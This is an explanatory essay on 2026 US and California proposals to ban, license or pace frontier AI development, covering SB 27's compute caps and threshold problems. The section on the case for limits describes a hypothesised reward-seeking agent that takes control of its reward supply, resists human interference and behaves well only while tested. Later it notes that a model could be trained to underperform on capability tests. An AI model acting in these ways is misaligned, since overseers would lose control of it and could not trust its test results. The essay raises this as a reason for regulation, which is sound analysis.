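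The bill would directly limit capability and set up a permit system for whatever remains legal. An individual who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the company.

The first definition may already be too broad. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI about as able as a person at most mental work, which is close to what the bill would ban.

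The bill's text goes further than the summary. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, it would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, and a system with any one of them would be banned. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking into computers.

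Suppose a laboratory's coding agent lets its researchers run 60 experiments a week instead of 40. People could argue about whether a 50 percent gain "greatly" accelerates research. But if the agent can also plan, run and write up even a small experiment without help, a prosecutor might say it already automates research.

The laboratory's lawyer could reasonably reply that the bill refers to automating the process of AI research and development, and that one experiment is a small part of that process. Courts also tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. But the sponsors weakened this reply by stating in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". *Reason* concludes that the bill would outlaw systems the leading laboratories already have, which seems right if the sponsors' description is accurate.

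The ban covers building, deploying, possessing and funding such a system, and its criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. A security researcher who kept a downloaded model that was good at hacking might therefore risk criminal penalties, even if they used it only to protect a hospital. A narrower list of traits, with a measurable threshold for each, would avoid much of this problem.

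Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. But Democrats take control of both houses in January, and Casar now wants a "skinny bill" that covers only recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support. That bill, too, would need to define the term, which the current bill mentions once but doesn't define.

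### Who could block a model under the other federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three less drastic bills that share a basic design. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a discussion draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would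 also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, which would help a company in Hugging Face's position.

One clause of the draft would allow CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also limit what goes into developing a model, which might include computing power, and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. No other federal bill on their list would grant a similar power.

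In an example with invented numbers, CAISI might limit growth by scoring models on a test where today's best model gets 100 points, and forbidding any company to gain more than 5 points a quarter. A company would have to hold back a new model that scored 112 after three months, or stop training it before it got that far. The clause's effect would depend heavily on who set the limit. If each company proposed its own, the limit would resemble the risk tiers that developers write for themselves under the EU's Code of Practice.

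The MONITOR Act would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without a licence. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise what the Trump administration already does, although a statute could add the published criteria and appeals that the current arrangement lacks.

The FRONTIER Act has changed since July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original bill, H.R. 9925, called for audits, risk frameworks and incident reports, with duties that increased with developer size. It would also have replaced the states' frontier AI laws with uniform national rules. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place and lets the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal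 safety standards.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which *Politico* published in October. Under that draft, the Commerce Department could not block a model by itself but would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

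| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who could stop a release | On what finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced | The new department; some systems are illegal from the start | The system is superintelligent or has a precursor trait, or has no federal approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous; a separate emergency power covers "serious and immediate danger" |
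| MONITOR Act | Introduced | The regulator, by withholding a licence | None needed, since the model stays unreleased until approved |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill text published | The regulator | The model is dangerous, though no binding standard defines this |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked, not introduced | A federal court | Commerce proves its case, and the court has considered the harm an order would do |

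(The wording on emergencies comes from Jacobs, as quoted in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).)

The proposals differ most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a developer is ready to release a new model, but evaluators disagree about whether it could help someone make a dangerous virus. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would have to wait until the regulator was satisfied. Under the SAFE AI Act, the developer could release a model that met the federal standards unless the Commerce Secretary decided to block it. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could release the model unless government lawyers persuaded a judge to stop it.

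Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved, because it lost two models in June to a letter based on evidence it was given only verbally. Hashim objects that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. He quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, who points out that the draft requires the court to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on sale. A judge would probably weigh that danger anyway, because Commerce has to prove it to get the order. The more serious problems are how long a contested case would take and how few judges could assess the evidence without relying on experts.

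The draft would also let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim says, however, that it has good provisions on company security, escaped models and automated research. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

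Timing is a weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the limits on growth could not apply until about September 2028.

### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced a package of AI bills that included a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). One of the bills, AB 1, would put state evaluators inside the largest developers. The package also includes SB 11, which Mowshowitz describes as an outright moratorium, and Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act.

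SB 27 would slow AI research rather than forbid a particular system. It applies to a "very large frontier developer", one that has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, explain its two main limits in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). The first caps the share of its computing that a company may use for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The second requires the company to wait before using a new model to help with that research.

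| Provision | Start date | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the share of computing used for frontier research | 1 April 2027 | The percentage |
| Waiting period before a new model may assist research | 1 April 2027 | The length |
| Power of the Office of Emergency Services to limit progress in other ways or set a minimum of computing for safety | July 2027 | The limits themselves, which the office would choose |
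| Independent checks on developers' reports | 1 October 2028 | |
| Daily fines of $1 million or a share of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | | The share |

The April date would be hard to meet because, under California's constitution, an ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, and an earlier start normally requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

If the legislature set the cap at 40 percent, a company using 600,000 of its million chips for research would have to move 200,000 to other work, such as answering customers' questions. If it owned two million chips a year later, it could use 800,000 for research, more than before the law. The cap therefore slows a company sharply at first, but less as it buys more chips, unless the state lowers the percentage.

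In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a much stricter allocation, such as reserving at least 70 percent of computing for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Companies would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. An auditor then wouldn't need to decide whether an experiment was really about safety, because a company that disguised ordinary research as safety work would be giving it to competitors.

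The waiting period restricts how a company can use a new model to develop the next one. If the period were six months, a company that finished a model on 1 April could sell it that day, test it, continue to train it and use it for safety and security. But until October the company could not let it run experiments for the next model, or use its ideas to improve how that model was trained. The period restarts whenever the model's weights change, so a company would probably keep an unchanged copy for research while it updated the version its customers use.

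Lifland and colleagues expect the cap to slow companies immediately and the waiting period to matter more later, once AI does most of the research. Without the waiting period, each new model would then help build its successor within days. A fixed delay would interrupt this process however capable the models became.

Compliance with SB 27 is easier to measure than compliance with a ban on superintelligence, since the bill relies on chips and dates. But it gives companies a lot of leeway, because it counts the operations that chips perform and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a company has 1,000 older chips and 1,000 newer ones that each do three times as many operations, and uses half its chips for research. Research takes 25 percent of its operations if the researchers get the older chips, and 75 percent if they get the newer ones.

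Another gap is that start-ups would face no waiting period. A small company could rent a large developer's new model and use it for AI research on the day it came out. Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would get back to the large developer. They also point out that only spending on models above 10^25 operations counts towards the $1 billion. A company that spent $3 billion on research, but only $900 million of it on models that large, would escape both limits.

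For the first 18 months, nobody independent would check the companies' figures, and the regulator would have no power to audit them. The fine might also be too small. At $1 million a day, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue that broke one rule all year would owe $365 million, less than 1 percent of that revenue. If the legislature filled in the blank with even 0.1 percent of revenue, the same company would owe up to $50 million a day.

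SB 27 could become much stronger from July 2027, when the state's Office of Emergency Services could start adding other limits on the rate of progress. Mowshowitz thinks these could include absolute limits on capability. As an emergency agency, the office would need to hire many specialists to use such a power well.

Several employees of leading laboratories have welcomed the bill. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called both SB 27 and AB 1 urgent. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon likes other parts of SB 27 but worries about capping research as a fraction of a company's computing. The worry is reasonable, because such a cap would affect companies very differently. A laboratory that had spent $1 billion but had no customers yet would have to find some or leave most of its chips idle.

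### The case for limits

The usual alternative to a capability limit is to let companies build a system, then test and monitor it. This works only if the tests are informative and someone can correct a failure. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that neither condition would hold for some agents.

Cohen and colleagues are concerned with agents trained to collect as much reward as possible over a long period. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind might find that the surest way to keep getting reward is to take control of whatever supplies it and stop people from interfering. Testing would not settle whether an agent would do this. An agent that can tell it is being tested has a reason to behave well until the test ends, and a test that gives it a real opportunity to take control is itself dangerous. They conclude that governments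 should not permit anyone to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should control the resources needed to build them.

The break-ins of 2026 support part of this argument. They happened while companies were testing what their models could do, which shows that testing a capable agent can harm outsiders. This weakens any rule that depends on testing an agent after it is built. But the break-ins are not evidence that present agents try to seize control of their rewards, because Anthropic found that its models had no aim beyond their task.

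Cohen and colleagues' argument is also limited to systems that plan over long periods to maximise a reward. A program that reads X-rays does not do this, nor does a chatbot that answers one question at a time. A law based on their argument could exempt such systems, but the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does not clearly do so.

By late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, which Lifland and colleagues quote. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked for the ability to slow down, so a person could sign without wanting any particular limit now.

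Some employees go further and support the Sanders and Casar bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, told the Associated Press that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity." Many of Scholz's colleagues would put the risk far lower, but people who think catastrophe is unlikely could still want more time before AI systems begin to improve themselves.

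Lifland and colleagues think the main benefit of SB 27 is time. They think the bill might gain "quite optimistically, a year or so", which researchers could use for safety work and governments could use to negotiate a longer slowdown. They also worry that the bill will come too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, also at the AI Futures Project, thinks there is an even chance that AI will outperform the best human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the bill's limits would start.

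### Objections and replies

Limits on capability would also delay useful things. Daniel Castro, president of the think tank ITIF, called a ban "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026), arguing that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower families' costs. His objection is strong against the Sanders and Casar bill, which would pause advanced development until a new department wrote its rules, but weaker against SB 27, which lets companies sell new models immediately and would probably leave more computing power for customers.

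Suppose delaying AI by a year would lead to a million deaths by postponing medical advances, and the catastrophe the bill's supporters fear would kill all eight billion people. The delay would save more lives on average if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by more than one in 8,000. Many people would accept that the risk is larger than one in 8,000, but it is much less clear that a delay would reduce it. That depends on whether anybody uses the year well and whether other countries slow down too.

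The most common reason for doubting that these bills would reduce the danger is that if American companies stop for a year and Chinese companies carry on, the danger may come from China instead. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer valuable secrets to steal. Sanders and Casar also want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls.

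The reply is convincing for a developer that mainly copies, since it cannot copy a model that nobody has built, but not for one that can advance by itself. It also gets weaker as Chinese research improves. A short American slowdown therefore looks easier to defend than a long one without an agreement.

A cap on new models does not affect downloadable models that people have already copied. But if most open models trail the frontier by some months, slowing the frontier also delays when anyone can download a model with a given dangerous ability. That benefit disappears if an open developer takes the lead, so a pacing law would have to cover both open and closed models.

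Some critics would also challenge these bills under the First Amendment. American courts have treated computer code as speech, for example in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about publishing encryption software. Publishing a model's weights, or a paper on how to train one, might therefore have some protection. But courts also consider what software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that code was speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function.

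On that reasoning, a limit on how many chips a company uses for research should be fairly easy to defend, since it doesn't depend on what anyone says. A ban on possessing or publishing a model would be harder to defend, and a ban on sharing research ideas harder still.

Another criticism is that such laws protect the largest companies from competition. Mowshowitz answers that the new California bills restrict only frontier laboratories, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be worse off than smaller rivals. This is clearly right for SB 27, but a licensing law could still favour incumbents if only companies with large legal departments could get through the application.

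### A threshold that weakens every year

SB 27 and the other frontier laws rely on compute thresholds, which become less effective as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

If a model needs 10^26 operations today, a developer who waits *t* years can match it with 10^26 ÷ 6^*t* operations.

| Months from now | Operations needed for the same capability |
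|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 |
| 6 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| 12 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 16 | 9.2 × 10^24 |
| 24 | 2.8 × 10^24 |

The compute needed for the same capability falls below 10^25 operations after a little more than 15 months. A model that California's SB 53 covers today could then have an equally capable successor that falls below even SB 27's lower threshold. The estimate is uncertain, but slower progress would only delay the problem. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the same fall would take about 25 months.

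A legislature could lower the threshold each year to keep catching the same capability. A threshold of 10^25 operations would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^23 after two years. At the rated speed Heim and Koessler give for the Nvidia A100, 100 of these processors could perform that many operations in about 15 weeks. Many universities and small companies could afford this, so a law written for a few giant companies would have to cover them too.

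Anthropic's experience suggests that the threshold has already become a poor guide to which models are most capable. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Those models, some of which had advanced the frontier, were therefore below the threshold in SB 53, a law meant for the most capable models. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training computation had usually been too high, which suggests that outsiders cannot reliably tell which developers exceed the threshold.

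SB 27's waiting period exempts models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, so a company could train a new model just below that threshold and use it for research at once, while its larger models waited. Lifland and colleagues think such a model could probably already beat the older, larger models that would have finished a wait of several months, and they recommend removing or revising the exemption.

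If efficiency improves sixfold a year, whether a new model just under the threshold can match a company's older models depends on how large those models are. In nine months, efficiency improves by a factor of 6^0.75, or about 3.8. The new model would match a nine-month-old model trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, but would be weaker than one trained with 8 × 10^25. The exemption is therefore a smaller loophole for a company with very large older models, unless efficiency is now improving faster than Ho and colleagues estimated. The long wait that the bill's supporters want would make the loophole larger.

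Computing still matters as training becomes more efficient. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Finding better training methods takes a huge number of experiments, which also need chips. SB 27's cap covers a company's total research computing, so it could slow the discovery of new methods even when a threshold for single models no longer identifies the dangerous ones. But the cap would have this effect only if it included work on smaller models, and Lifland and colleagues worry that it might not.

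### Other yardsticks

A law could measure ability directly. Lifland and colleagues suggest a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale, with some private tests to make cheating harder. Private tests would be important under a cap because a company close to the legal limit would want a low score, rather than the usual high one, and could train its model to fail.

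Another possibility is perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. For each word, the model gives a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the correct words probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a model gives the four words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product of these probabilities is 1/256, so the perplexity is 256^(1/4), or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, and perfect prediction would give 1.

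Perplexity has some advantages for a regulator. It changes smoothly as training proceeds, so an inspector could follow a model's progress before it became a product. An official test could use articles written after training ended, which the model could not have memorised. Regulators would have to calculate perplexity per character, because models divide text into different units.

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is a poor guide to what a finished agent can do. Training a model to follow instructions often makes it worse at predicting ordinary text but far more useful. Giving it tools, or more computing time to work on an answer, can improve its results without changing its perplexity. A company could also make the figure worse on purpose. Perplexity might help to check a limit on the early, most expensive part of training, but a law that relied on it alone would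 miss much of the later improvement.

Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company, and the law would set a maximum, such as less than 1 percent per month. That limit is generous, since a company that stayed close to it for a year would pose a total risk of about 11 percent. They present the figure only as an illustration, and admit that such judgments are subjective and would give an incompetent or malicious government more room to do harm. Nobody can yet measure existential risk to the nearest percentage point, so two honest assessors could disagree about whether the same company is within the limit.
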